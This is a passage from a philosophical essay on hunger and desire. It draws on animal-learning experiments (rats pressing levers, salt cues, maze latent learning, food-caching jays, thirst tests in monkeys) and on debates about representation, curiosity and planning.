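5. So the state that moved them to press was one that valued the food, and hunger affected their pressing only by way of that state.

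Someone who thinks hunger is a desire might question the second step. The rats had eaten the new food only when they were full, so perhaps they did not know that it would relieve hunger. Similarly, a person who has eaten olives only when she wasn't hungry might not think of them when she is starving.

That reply does not help Matthen much. It would work if hunger were a desire for nourishment or for something filling, but he says that hunger is a desire *to eat*, and the rats knew that pressing led to something they could eat, since they had already eaten it. The reply also does not explain the rats that became full. They were no longer hungry, but their pressing did not fall, so a present desire to eat was not what moved them.

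In a footnote, Matthen attributes his disagreement with Schroeder and Butlin to different definitions of a derived desire. For him, a desire is derived if the subject reached it by reasoning from a more general desire, as I might reason from wanting to visit my sister to wanting a ticket. Nobody reasons their way to hunger, so it is underived. Schroeder and Butlin, he says, call a desire derived whenever it results from applying a condition to a more general disposition, however that happens. If the hypothalamus is disposed to keep energy steady, and energy is low, the resulting urge to eat is derived in their sense.

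This seems to settle much of the disagreement with Schroeder. Both sides can say that the body produces hunger to keep its energy steady and that the animal does no reasoning about it. They would still disagree about whether the reward is eating or the return to balance.

It is a much weaker reply to Butlin, who denies that hunger is a desire of either sort. His argument rests on how hunger affects rats' lever pressing and does not need the notion of a "derived" desire. If hunger is a desire to eat, Matthen needs to explain why the hungry rats pressed no faster than before, and the footnote does not.

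### The salt cue

Another experiment seems to show the opposite of incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, worked with twelve rats that had tubes running into their mouths. Each time a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a solution about three times as salty as seawater then squirted into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The squirts came whatever the rats did.

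After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

One night, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day, they presented the levers without any squirts. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the salt lever's place before the lever came out. The drugs did not make the sugar lever or the neutral lever more attractive.

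None of the rats had tasted the salt solution in this new state, so they could not have learned in the usual way that it was now worth having. When they tasted it later that day, they mostly licked as rats do at pleasant tastes. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, they were again much less attracted to the lever.

The rats may at some point have been a little short of salt and eaten slightly salty food then, but they had only ever known this lever as a warning of something disgusting. If they had treated it according to its past value, as the full rats treated the lever for pellets, they would have backed away.

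Salt need may have inborn effects that hunger for a new kind of pellet lacks, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments, rats needing salt for the first time did not take actions that would have brought them salt. So the difference seems to depend partly on what the rat has to do.

### Cues and deliberate actions

In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine had already proposed that hunger and similar states affect behaviour through two processes. The Pavlovian process works through signals that have accompanied food or drink. A signal for food affects a hungry animal at once, even if the animal has never had that food while hungry. The instrumental process works through knowledge of what an action brings about, and an action performed for its outcome depends on the value the animal has learned to give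 that outcome.

If this proposal is right, the two experiments don't conflict, even though both used a metal lever, because the lever was a signal for salt in one and a means of getting pellets in the other.

There was already a hint of this in Balleine's own 1992 experiments. After pressing the lever, his rats had to push open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom pushed the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often went to the flap. So the change in hunger directly affected what rats did at the flap, right next to the food, but they went on pressing the lever as before.

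Balleine and colleagues tested this by training thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for a sugar solution, either pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, or the reverse. After a single session, eight rats immediately received an injection that made them ill. Another eight received it six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. The next day, in extinction (when no sugar was given), the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action too.

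The same point may explain a disagreement about illness. In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson found that making rats ill once after they ate sugar did not reduce their lever pressing unless they tasted the sugar again. Robert Rescorla then reported that pressing fell even without a second taste. His rats did not have to push a flap to get their food, so pressing the lever led almost directly to it. Balleine and colleagues point out that in one of their earlier studies, removing the flap made lever pressing directly sensitive to hunger.

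Dickinson has described a similar experience of his own in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine, and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off for the market stalls to find more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Until he saw it, he was still acting on the value watermelon had for him before he was sick.

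The reason distance matters is less clear. Perhaps the body's specific reactions, such as nausea or salivation, are tied to things about to happen and weaken when those things are even a few seconds or steps away. A more general sense of how good a plan is may extend to much more distant outcomes, but the animal builds that sense from past experience and has to correct it with new experience.

In some experiments, however, rats that need salt press a lever that has brought them salt before, even though they have never tasted salt while needing it. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas trained some rats to press for salty water and gave them plain water free, and did the reverse with others. When the rats were later made to need salt, the two groups pressed equally often. If they had been pressing to get salt, those that had earned plain water should have pressed less. Apparently the place had become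 a signal for salt, which prompted the rats to do whatever they usually did there.

### "Wanting" and wanting

Berridge calls the pull of a signal or a reward "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from the ordinary desire of someone who has a goal in mind. Its technical name is incentive salience, and it depends on brain systems that use dopamine. "Wanting" normally adds urgency to ordinary desires, but either can occur without the other. An addict may "want" a drug intensely while sincerely desiring to give it up.

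"Wanting" can also change without any change in the feelings a person reports. In a study that Berridge describes, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but thirsty people who had seen happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The faces had no such effects on people who were not thirsty.

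Robinson and Berridge describe the change in the salt rats with a formula. Leaving aside rewards still further in the future, it is:

- present pull of a cue = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) stands for the effect of the animal's present state. When the state is the same as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue keeps its learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and salt need raises κ to 1,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3, the lever's pull becomes −2 + 3 = 1, so the rat approaches it. Multiplying the learned value by κ would instead give −2,000 and make the lever more repulsive.

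The formula shows how a cue's value can change sign without new learning, but it does not explain how the brain picks out the right cue. The drugs did not make the sugar lever more attractive, so κ has to be large for salt cues but not for sugar cues. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever brings back a memory of the salty taste, and that the need for salt gives this taste a new value. Such a memory would be an idea even in Hume's narrow sense, since it is a fainter copy of a sensation.

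Even with that memory, the rats gnawed a metal lever, although nothing they had ever done to it had brought them salt. That would be a strange way to act on a desire for salt and a view about how to get it. "Wanting" seems to draw an animal towards whatever carries the value, whether or not approaching it will help.

### What each position has to give up

Schroeder can explain the lever experiments without much trouble. If the desire for balance belongs to the hypothalamus, we shouldn't expect that desire alone to make the rat press the lever, because the hypothalamus presumably has no information about levers. But then the rat itself does not desire balance, and hunger is a derived desire only in the sense that part of the body produced it for a purpose. Schroeder would also have to drop the claim that only a return to balance is rewarding, since taste plainly contributes to reward. If he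 accepts that eating is rewarding in its own right, then on his own theory the desire to eat is basic, which is close to Matthen's view.

Butlin's view fits the lever experiments best, but it fits badly with the flap and the salt cue, where a bodily state changed behaviour before the animal had learned anything about the value of food or salt in that state. The mice with stimulated hunger neurons also ate the first time, without training. He could reply that desires do not explain this kind of behaviour, because the animal is responding to a signal or to the food itself and is not acting for the sake of an outcome. This implies that a newborn searching for the breast does not want milk, or anything else. Butlin may accept that, as Feinberg probably would have. The same claim is harder to make about an adult dog at its bowl, though he could say that the dog desires this food *because* hunger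 has made it worth eating.

The salt rats partly support Matthen, because their new state moved them at once and without any supplement, as he says hunger does. But that state did not specify what to do, and a desire should have at least some connection with getting what it is for. The lever experiments are a bigger problem for him. On his definition of desire and learning, a rat that earns food while hungry learns to press *when it is hungry*. Balleine's hungry rats learned to press, but then pressed just as much when they were full. Their pressing came to depend on hunger only after they had eaten the pellets both when hungry and when full.

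He could restrict hunger to the act of eating and attribute the search for food to other states. His fourth mark suggests this, since hunger is supposed to aim at one kind of act, and the dog with its nose in the bowl would be a clear case. But he also argues that animals need a desire to eat because they have to travel for food and learn where to find it, and hunger has the weakest direct influence on those distant, learned actions.

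For the same reason, Matthen's evidence from his own experience cannot show whether he or Butlin is right. He has eaten sandwiches while hungry many times, so he has already learned their value in that state. He would feel the same inclination to get a sandwich whether hunger is itself a desire to eat or only raises the value of sandwiches and so leads him to desire one. To notice a difference, he would need to be hungry in front of a food that he had eaten only when full.

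## Search for food that is out of reach of the senses

The rats in the lever experiments had a lever or a food flap in front of them, but a hungry animal often can't see or smell any food. It still moves about in ways that tend to lead to a meal. Search here means behaviour that raises the chance of finding something the animal does not currently detect.

A hungry dog that wanders the neighbourhood is searching in this sense, even if it has no particular object in mind, because wandering makes it more likely to come across food than staying in its basket would. A dog that paces a closed kitchen until its owner comes home with dinner is not searching, because pacing does not affect when dinner arrives. To say that the wandering dog is looking *for food*, we should also require that something in it suits its movements to finding food. One way to check is to ask what the animal must retain from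 one moment to the next for its search to work.

### A bacterium that compares now with a moment ago

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the sugar at its front end is hardly different from the sugar at its back. That is why it has to compare concentrations over time. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, points out that nothing can detect a change without some memory, and traces the discovery of memory in bacteria to work by Macnab and Koshland in 1972.

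When the cell's flagella turn one way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along in a run. When some turn the other way, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme inside it, and the enzyme activates a protein that makes the flagella turn in the tumbling direction. Sugar binding to the receptors slows the enzyme, so the cell tumbles less.

Other enzymes gradually attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which brings the tumbling back to its usual rate. Without these tags, a cell in rich broth would swim straight indefinitely. When the sugar level falls, the cell removes tags. The receptors respond to the sugar at once, but the number of tags lags a few seconds behind, so the cell is roughly comparing the last second with the three or so seconds before it.

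Suppose a cell has been at a sugar level of 100 for some time. It then swims up a gradient for four seconds, tumbles, and happens to come straight back down.

| Second | Sugar now | Average of the three seconds before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 102 | 100 | +2 |
| 2 | 104 | 100.7 | +3.3 |
| 3 | 106 | 102 | +4 |
| 4 | 108 | 104 | +4 |
| 5 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 6 | 104 | 106.7 | −2.7 |

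The sugar is at 104 in both second 2 and second 6, yet the cell is less likely to tumble in second 2, on the way up, than in second 6, on the way down. Only the tags can account for this. If the cell had reached a region where the level was 108 everywhere, the difference would have dropped to zero within three seconds, and the cell would have tumbled about as often as it did at 100.

So the cell has to store how much sugar there was a few seconds ago. It need not store where the sugar comes from, where the cell has been, or that sugar is food. Even "sugar" may be too specific a description of what it stores, since sugar-like molecules also attract it. The cell's behavior is also a doubtful case of looking for something absent, because some of the sugar is already touching the cell, even if the source is far away.

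Lyon would think this description too simple. A single *E. coli* has more than 10,000 receptors, and an observer who records only runs and tumbles, averaged over many cells, will miss much of what each cell does. She compares this to studying people by noting only whether they are walking or standing. The cell may well store more information than it needs to climb a gradient, but recording more kinds of movement would not by itself show that it stores any information about food.

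Lyon also distinguishes a broad sense of memory, in which an organism retains information for any length of time, from a narrow one, in which the information is no longer tied to an immediate stimulus. The tags are memory in the broad sense. They hardly meet the narrow one, because they keep adjusting to whatever is on the receptors. (Whether a memory of this sort makes bacteria cognitive is a further question.)

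### A worm that stays close for a while

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons and eats bacteria. In a common experiment, researchers lift a worm off its food and put it on a bare plate. For several minutes, often up to about 15, the worm repeatedly backs up and turns sharply, which keeps it in a small area. It then turns less and less, and by about half an hour it mostly makes long forward runs that carry it far from where it started.

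This is a sensible way to search in the wild because bacteria grow in patches. A worm that has just lost its food is probably still near some, but if it has found nothing for half an hour, it probably isn't.

To search this way, the worm needs an internal state that food sets and that fades over minutes. It doesn't need to know where the food was, because frequent turning keeps it near its present position. This is clear on the bare plate, where the worm searches closely around a spot that has never had food.

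Whether the worm has made a mistake depends on how we read the fading state. If the state represents food as nearby, it is false on the bare plate. If it represents only that the worm ate recently, it is true. If it amounts to a command to turn often, it is neither true nor false, and the worm obeys it. The worm would move the same way on all three readings. A kitchen timer that started when the food ran out could control the turning just as well, so the experiment gives us no reason to attribute more to the state than "ate recently", and perhaps not even that. Still, the state is closer to being about food than the bacterium's tags are, because losing food triggers it and its effect lasts long after the food has gone.

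### Rats that had already seen the maze

*Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, describes the best-known experiment on this question, which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. They put three groups of hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. Another never found food there and improved very little. The third found no food until the eleventh day, but then soon caught up with the first group and became faster. During the first ten days, these rats must have learned something about the maze that they had no reason to use until they found food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

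A defender of drive reduction could object that the rats did get a reward during the ten days. *Tell me why* itself suggests that leaving the maze was a small reward. If the experimenter always lifted the rats out at the far end, relief at leaving might have strengthened the correct turns a little, and food then gave the rats a reason to hurry.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) summarises an experiment by Karn and Munn that helps with this objection. Some rats explored an empty maze on five days, and each visit ended when they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for as long, but the experimenters took them out from wherever they were. Two more groups only got used to confinement, and a last group first entered the maze when the food was already there. The rats whose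 visits ended at the future food place later learned fastest, as the objector would expect. But the rats taken out from wherever they were also learned faster than those that had never explored. Leaving the maze could not have taught them the way to one particular place, and being used to confinement did not help the other groups in the same way.

*Place vs. Response Learning* lists three things that Tolman and his colleagues thought the rats might have learned. The rats might have learned to prefer paths with certain features, such as a pattern of knotholes, to turn right at the junction, or to head for a place in the room, such as the spot under the window. Tolman's group dismissed the first possibility because earlier work suggested that rats have trouble using such cues. A habit of turning right doesn't stand for food or for a place, but a tendency to head for the window at least depends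 on keeping track of a place.

Menezes and colleagues model latent learning in a way that needs neither a chain of turns nor a picture of the whole maze. Their simulated animal, a computer program, stores how often and how soon each action has led to each place. It stores separately how much reward each place holds. To choose, it combines the two:

- value of an action = the sum, over all places, of (expected visits to that place × reward there)

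Suppose that, after some exploring, the expected visits to the end box are 0.45 for a right turn and 0.10 for a left turn. While the box is empty, its reward is 0, so both turns are worth 0. Then the program finds food worth 5 there, which makes the right turn worth 2.25 and the left turn 0.5. The program now ranks the right turn higher, although it has learned nothing new about the layout.

In the simulations, once a reward was introduced, programs that had explored for 50 unrewarded trials learned faster than programs that had not. Exploring helped most when it ended at the place where the reward would later be, because the stored expectations depend on the routes the program has taken. The same was true of Karn and Munn's rats, which also benefited most from exploring that ended at the future reward place.

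In this model, the animal learns only about places before there is any food. The model later adds food as a number attached to one of those places. A real rat may remember the food itself, as the salt rats may have remembered the salty taste, but latent learning does not require this memory.

The stored information can also mislead. Menezes and colleagues describe a study by Sutherland and Linggard in which rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had previously been on a platform in the wrong place were at first slower to find the right one than rats that had never seen the pool, though they soon became faster. Familiarity with the pool alone should not have slowed them down. Either they had stored the earlier place as the platform's location, which would be a clear case of misrepresentation, or they had a habit of swimming that way.

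Tolman thought that rats went further and formed a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. In his most famous experiment on this, in 1946, rats learned a roundabout path to food, then found it blocked and had 18 new paths to choose from. Of the 53 rats whose choices he and his colleagues reported, 19 took the path that led almost directly to where the food had been. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 47 such experiments, including the original. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them, and favoured paths next to the old route in 32 per cent. Tolman's maze also had a lamp behind the food, and in later studies with people, the apparent shortcuts depended on a similar visual cue.

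This weakens the case for a map that lets a rat work out a route it has never taken. It doesn't affect the evidence for latent learning, since the rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze only had to use corridors they already knew. Tolman also may not have meant "map" in the modern sense. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps* that philosophers and psychologists distort his 1948 article when they read it as an early explanation in terms of representations.

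### Whether absence requires representation

At the first junction the rat cannot see the food, yet it turns the right way. Many philosophers think this alone shows that something in the rat stands for the food or its place. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave the idea its best-known form in 1994. Some researchers had built simple robots that moved around without any inner model of the world, and had concluded that animals and people might not need one either. Clark and Toribio replied that the robots had only faced easy problems, in which the surroundings supplied a signal to guide each movement. They called harder problems, which lack such a signal, "representation-hungry".

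One of their examples concerns macaques. A monkey that has groomed a high-ranking female can expect her support in a fight, so it is wise for others not to pick a fight with it. They do avoid it, long after the grooming has stopped. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The monkeys behave suitably towards something that is no longer there.
2. To do so, they need information about it.
3. Nothing in their surroundings now supplies that information.
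4. So something inside them must supply it, by standing in for what is absent.

Clark and Toribio apply the same reasoning to abstract properties, such as belonging to the pope, because a ring and a robe can both belong to him without sharing any feature that the senses can detect.

In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin reply with an example. A woman has to walk round a sideboard in her hallway. One day somebody removes it, and in the dark she takes the same curve as before. What happens inside her may be exactly what happened the day before. If it represented the sideboard then, it still does. But if it was only a trained way of moving, removing the sideboard cannot have turned it into a representation. The sideboard's absence therefore makes no difference to whether she represents it, and we first have to find out whether she needed a representation while it was there.

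Degenaar and Myin recognize that this case is slightly contrived, since people normally avoid sideboards that are actually there. So they turn to mental imagery, which is normally about absent things. Many scientists think that imagining something partly involves repeating what one does when seeing it. For example, people who picture an object tend to make the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. If seeing involves representations, imagining probably does too. But if seeing is just a skilled way of exploring one's surroundings, imagining could be a partial rehearsal of that skill. The volunteers who pictured their favourite meals after an injection of ghrelin certainly had food in mind, but on Degenaar and Myin's view it would not follow that they had an inner state that stood for it.

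Degenaar and Myin object to defining a representation as any state that helps an animal deal with absent things. They argue that no experiment could then count for or against the claim that such a state is a representation, and that calling it one would no longer help explain what the animal can do.

The example of the bacterium supports them. The sugar level of three seconds ago is absent, and the cell needs information about it that its surroundings no longer supply. If absence were enough for representation, the cell's methyl tags would represent the past. Some people will accept that, but few of them would say it makes a bacterium relevantly like a monkey that remembers who groomed whom.

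Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, also rejects representations but thinks Degenaar and Myin misread their opponents. Clark and Toribio say only that representations seem necessary at first sight, and that nobody has yet explained the harder cases without them. Their challenge is to produce such an explanation, and showing that absence doesn't strictly entail representation doesn't meet it.

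Facchin denies the third step. The surroundings often supply the information even when the thing itself is out of reach of the senses. A tourist who lands at an airport 60 kilometres from Milan can get to the cathedral on her first visit by following signs and asking people. Some wasps chemically mark the places they have visited, so they don't have to remember them. Some robots with no memory store can learn to solve T-mazes, because the position they take along the wall preserves the information about which way to turn.

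Rats leave scent behind them, so Facchin's point might apply to Tolman and Honzik's maze as well. But scent alone can hardly explain the rats' behavior. They had been laying trails for ten days without taking the shortest way, and finding food changed their route. At the first junction on the next day, the food was as far out of reach as the empty box had been, so something in the rats had changed.

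Whereas the woman in the hallway repeated an old movement, they combined what they had learned about the maze with what they had just found at the end of it, and changed their behaviour as a result. I would expect a trained movement to persist after a sideboard is removed, but finding food in a box does not reorganise it. Degenaar and Myin could accept this, because they allow that there may be reasons other than absence to credit animals with representations.

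The main evidence that the rats have representations is therefore that they combined two things they had learned at different times. The distance of the food adds little to this evidence.

### Curiosity

The rats could learn the maze only because they moved through it. Their hunger may have kept them moving, but animals also explore when they don't need to look for food. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* cites a study in which infant rats ran up and down the corridors of a new maze and sniffed in its corners while their brains built a map of it. Monkeys and pigeons will give something up to learn whether a reward is coming, when they can do nothing to affect it.

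Philosophers have usually taken curiosity to be a desire to know something. On that view, the young rats would need some idea of knowing, and it is controversial whether even monkeys can think about states of mind. A newer proposal is that a curious animal has a question in mind, such as "What is around here?" The paper objects that a simple question is either answered or not, while a rat's interest in a maze fades gradually as the maze becomes familiar. One could suppose a more elaborate question, answered once the animal knows enough landmarks to find its way around, but that is a lot to attribute to a rat, let alone a bee.

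The paper proposes a simpler account, in which a signal in an animal's brain registers a failure to recognise a thing or to predict what will happen. This signal produces urges to approach, look and sniff, and makes these actions attractive. Learning is rewarding and weakens the signal, so the urges gradually fade. The psychologists Kidd and Hayden had already described curiosity as a drive for information, and the paper suggests that they may have meant something similar. Curiosity would then work much as hunger does on the simplest accounts. Its function is to get knowledge, but the animal need not have knowledge in mind.

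The urges need not be fixed movements. In one experiment, people used keys to move a figure on a screen, and were quicker to move it towards a pleasant word than away from one, whether that meant going up or down. Apparently their urge was to get closer to the word, and they chose the key afterwards.

This theory does not require the animal to have any thought about knowing, but it does require representation. According to the paper, the signal represents the animal's ignorance because carrying information about that ignorance is what keeps the signal in existence. Hutto and Myin would presumably deny that this gives the signal any content. The pigeons are also harder to explain than the young rats. An urge to sniff and look around accounts well for a rat in a new maze, but a pigeon that gives something up for advance news of its food has to choose an action that brings it nothing else. The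 theory can explain this choice if such news was rewarding in the past and so strengthened it. The pigeon, too, could then seek information without any idea of what it is to know.

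## Planning for hunger not yet felt

Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences first. An animal can search successfully without knowing where any path leads, and a habit only repeats what has worked before. All three can look the same from outside. A rat that turns left at a fork and reaches some cheese might be searching, following a habit or planning.

Suppose a rat reaches a fork where the left path leads to cheese, which is worth 8 to it when hungry, and the right path leads to grain, which is worth 5. A rat acting from habit stores one number for each turn, learned from past meals. A planning rat stores what each turn leads to and, separately, what each food is worth. The rat then eats cheese in a different cage and becomes ill, so cheese is worth 0 to it when it returns to the fork the next day.

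| | Left turn | Right turn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, before the illness | 8 | 5 | left |
| Habit, after the illness | 8 | 5 | left |
| Planning, before the illness | cheese, 8 | grain, 5 | left |
| Planning, after the illness | cheese, 0 | grain, 5 | right |

The habit weakens only after the rat has gone left again and found cheese it no longer wants. The planning rat turns right at the first opportunity. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, call choosing by habit model-free and choosing by planning model-based, because planning uses a model of what each action leads to.

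The simulated animal that stored its expected visits to each place would also turn right after the illness, without working through a route. Changing the routes is a stricter test of planning. Suppose the rat never became ill, and each path runs through a middle room. The experimenter places the rat directly in each middle room, and it finds that the left one now leads to the grain and the right one to the cheese. Back at the fork, a planner can combine the two halves of each route and turn right. A rat that had stored only how often each turn ended at the cheese would still go left.

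The rat does not need to think about hunger to plan in either test. It is hungry when it chooses, and its hunger determines how much it values each food, so it only has to work out where the foods are.

### Full today, hungry tomorrow

Suppose an animal that has just eaten finds a nut. The nut is worth 1 to it now and will be worth 9 tomorrow morning, when it will be hungry. The effort of carrying the nut home has a value of −2, so the trip loses 1 at the nut's present value and gains 7 at tomorrow's. Through incentive learning, the animal may already know what nuts are worth when it is hungry, but to choose well it has to use that value while it is full.

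It could do this by predicting that it will be hungry, but there are easier ways. It may have an inborn urge to store nuts, or a habit of doing so. Or it may have learned that nuts at home are good in the morning, without considering its own condition. Even the woman at the fish counter need not think of hunger if she is just buying what is on her list.

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act to meet a need they do not currently have. On this view, other animals may prepare for the future, but only through inborn behaviour, as when a squirrel buries nuts every autumn, or in response to a present drive. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, held that the evidence still suggested that only humans are capable of "mental time travel", the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future.

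*Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* describes a test the psychologist Endel Tulving took from an Estonian story. A girl dreams of a pudding she cannot eat because she has no spoon, so the next night she goes to bed with one under her pillow. To pass the "spoon test", an animal must prepare something in one place for use in another, for a need that nothing around it brings to mind. Thomas Suddendorf thinks the hardest part of testing animals is making sure they do not already want the reward.

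### Jays that went without breakfast

Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues published the best-known test in 2007. They used eight western scrub-jays, birds of the crow family that hide food and come back for it later. On six consecutive mornings, each jay spent two hours in one of two rooms. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. According to *Time in mind*, a recent review, the only food at this stage was powdered, so the jays could not hide any.

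Then, one evening, the jays unexpectedly got whole pine nuts and could hide them in either room. *Time in mind* reports that, although full, they hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in fifty. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment, in which one room offered peanuts in the morning and the other kibble. The jays preferred to store in each room the food it lacked.

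These results are impressive because the jays had only one chance to store food and had never stored any in these rooms before, so no earlier success could have trained them to do it. But the second experiment has less to do with hunger than the first, since a jay would have had breakfast in either room. At most, the jay was providing for a future appetite for a particular food.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may tend to store a food in places where they have not found it before. A jay with this tendency would put its pine nuts in the room without breakfast even if it never thought about the next morning. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, call this tendency compensatory caching. It would be useful in the wild, because a thief that raids one place gets only part of the store. Amodio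 and colleagues mention American crows that carried walnuts up to two kilometres from the trees before hiding them.

Also in 2007, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tried to separate what scrub-jays want when they hide food from what they want when they recover it. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but will still eat another. The experimenters fed jays their fill of one food, then let them hide that food and a second one. Before some of the jays recovered their stores, the experimenters fed them their fill of the second food, so that they would now want the first. According to Amodio and colleagues' summary, the jays preferred to store the food they would lack later, even though they had little desire for it at the time.

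These jays stored and recovered food several times, so they could have learned from the first recovery. A jay that finds a food it wants may remember hiding it there, and the reward may then make the jay more likely to store food that way again. This explanation requires a good memory but no foresight. Compensatory caching can explain Raby's experiment, but this explanation cannot, because the jays in that experiment stored food only once.

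Researchers also disagree about what Correia's jays did. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* cites a later objection from Suddendorf and Corballis that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. Both descriptions could be partly right if the jays only stored less of the other food. The food that would become more desirable would then make up a larger share of what they stored, even though they stored no more of it.

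### Monkeys, dates and thirst

Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006), in *Anticipation of future events in squirrel monkeys (Saimiri sciureus) and rats*, tested the hypothesis with thirst. They took away the water bottle of an animal that was not thirsty and let it choose between a smaller and a larger amount of food. In the monkeys' test, as described in The New York Times, the choice was between one piece of date and four. The water came back after three hours if a monkey took four pieces, but after half an hour if it took one. The monkeys had always taken four, but they learned to take one. When the experimenters stopped withholding water, the monkeys went back to taking four. Rats in a similar test did not change their choice.

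Paxton and Hampton (2009), in *Tests of planning and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, point out that the earlier study tested only two monkeys. When they used the same method with rhesus monkeys, the animals did not change their choices to avoid thirst. In four further experiments, the monkeys acted to prevent later thirst only when the consequence followed soon after the choice. Paxton and Hampton conclude that the monkeys had trouble connecting an action with a much later result, and that their failure does not support the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

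That seems right, but it also makes the successes less impressive. If ordinary learning can work across a short delay, a monkey that prevents thirst after a short delay may only have learned which choice turns out better. The squirrel monkeys may have done the same over a longer delay, since they changed their choice only after experiencing the results. A monkey that chose correctly before experiencing the consequences of either choice would be stronger evidence of planning. Raby's jays at least came close to doing this.

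### Knowing that one will feel different

Suddendorf and Corballis compare imagining the future to putting on a play. The stage is a memory that can hold an imagined scene alongside the real one, and the playwright combines old memories into new scenes. The play also needs actors, a realistic set, a director who tries out different versions, and a producer who can hold back a present urge for the sake of the plan. They argue that an animal lacking any one of these might fail to plan.

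The planner's understanding of its future self matters most for hunger. Suddendorf and Corballis think a planner may have to understand that its future self can have mental states that differ from its present ones. They connect this with children's realization, between the ages of three and four, that another person can believe something false. In their view, the available evidence suggested that great apes lack this understanding.

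A jay may not need to think about its own mind to store breakfast. It could simply expect pine nuts to be worth more in a certain room in the morning. People often plan this way too. Someone who packs an umbrella usually thinks about rain and seldom about being wet. Suddendorf and Corballis could reply that such a jay anticipates something about the nuts but nothing about hunger. That reply is fair, but it implies that an animal could provide for a future hunger without having any idea of hunger.

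### Three rooms and two cycles

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensatory caching would lead to opposite choices. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in turn over nine mornings, while food was available on every other morning. For a jay that found food on the first morning, the pattern was as follows:

| Room | Days visited | Visits with food | Next visit | Food due then? |
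|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4, 7 | 2 of 3 | Day 10 | no |
| Second | 2, 5, 8 | 1 of 3 | Day 11 | yes |
| Third | 3, 6, 9 | 2 of 3 | Day 12 | no |

A jay that planned ahead should store food in the first room, and perhaps the third, while one that compensated for past shortages should choose the second, where it had found food least often.

The six jays that completed this experiment did not consistently plan or compensate. When the researchers compared nine statistical models of the results, the model in which the jays spread their food evenly had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. In an earlier version with two foods, the best model had a probability of 0.997. In that model, each jay had its own favourite food and the rooms made no difference. But one of the six jays in that version hid nothing, and another hid only one item.

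Amodio and colleagues say their experiments are evidence against very large effects but might have missed smaller ones. Each jay had only one test trial per experiment, and the changing pattern may have been unlike anything jays deal with in the wild.

The jays may also have had little hunger to plan for. They had gone without food for about an hour and a half before each visit and went back to the aviary after fifteen minutes in the room, whereas Raby's scrub-jays waited two hours for breakfast. So even a jay that could foresee the tenth morning might not have thought it worth preparing for.

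*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, finds the same unevenness across species. Scrub-jays passed the breakfast test but Canada jays did not, and squirrel monkeys passed the thirst test while rats and rhesus monkeys failed it. Some of the results have also failed to replicate. If foresight explains the successes, it is odd that scrub-jays would show it and Canada jays, which also live by hiding food, would not. However, the groups were so small that chance may account for some of these differences.

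### A simulated bird that never looks ahead

Brea and colleagues wrote a computer model of a food-storing bird and ran it through 28 published experiments, including eleven on planning. The simulated bird has a separate hunger for each food, a memory of what it hid where and how long ago, and a number for each combination of food and hiding place. The higher this number, or weight, the more likely the bird is to hide that food there. Two rules change the weights:

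- While the bird is very hungry for a food near a hiding place, the weight for storing that food there slowly rises.
- When the bird later looks for what it has hidden, the weight rises if the food is there and fresh, and falls if the food is spoiled or gone.

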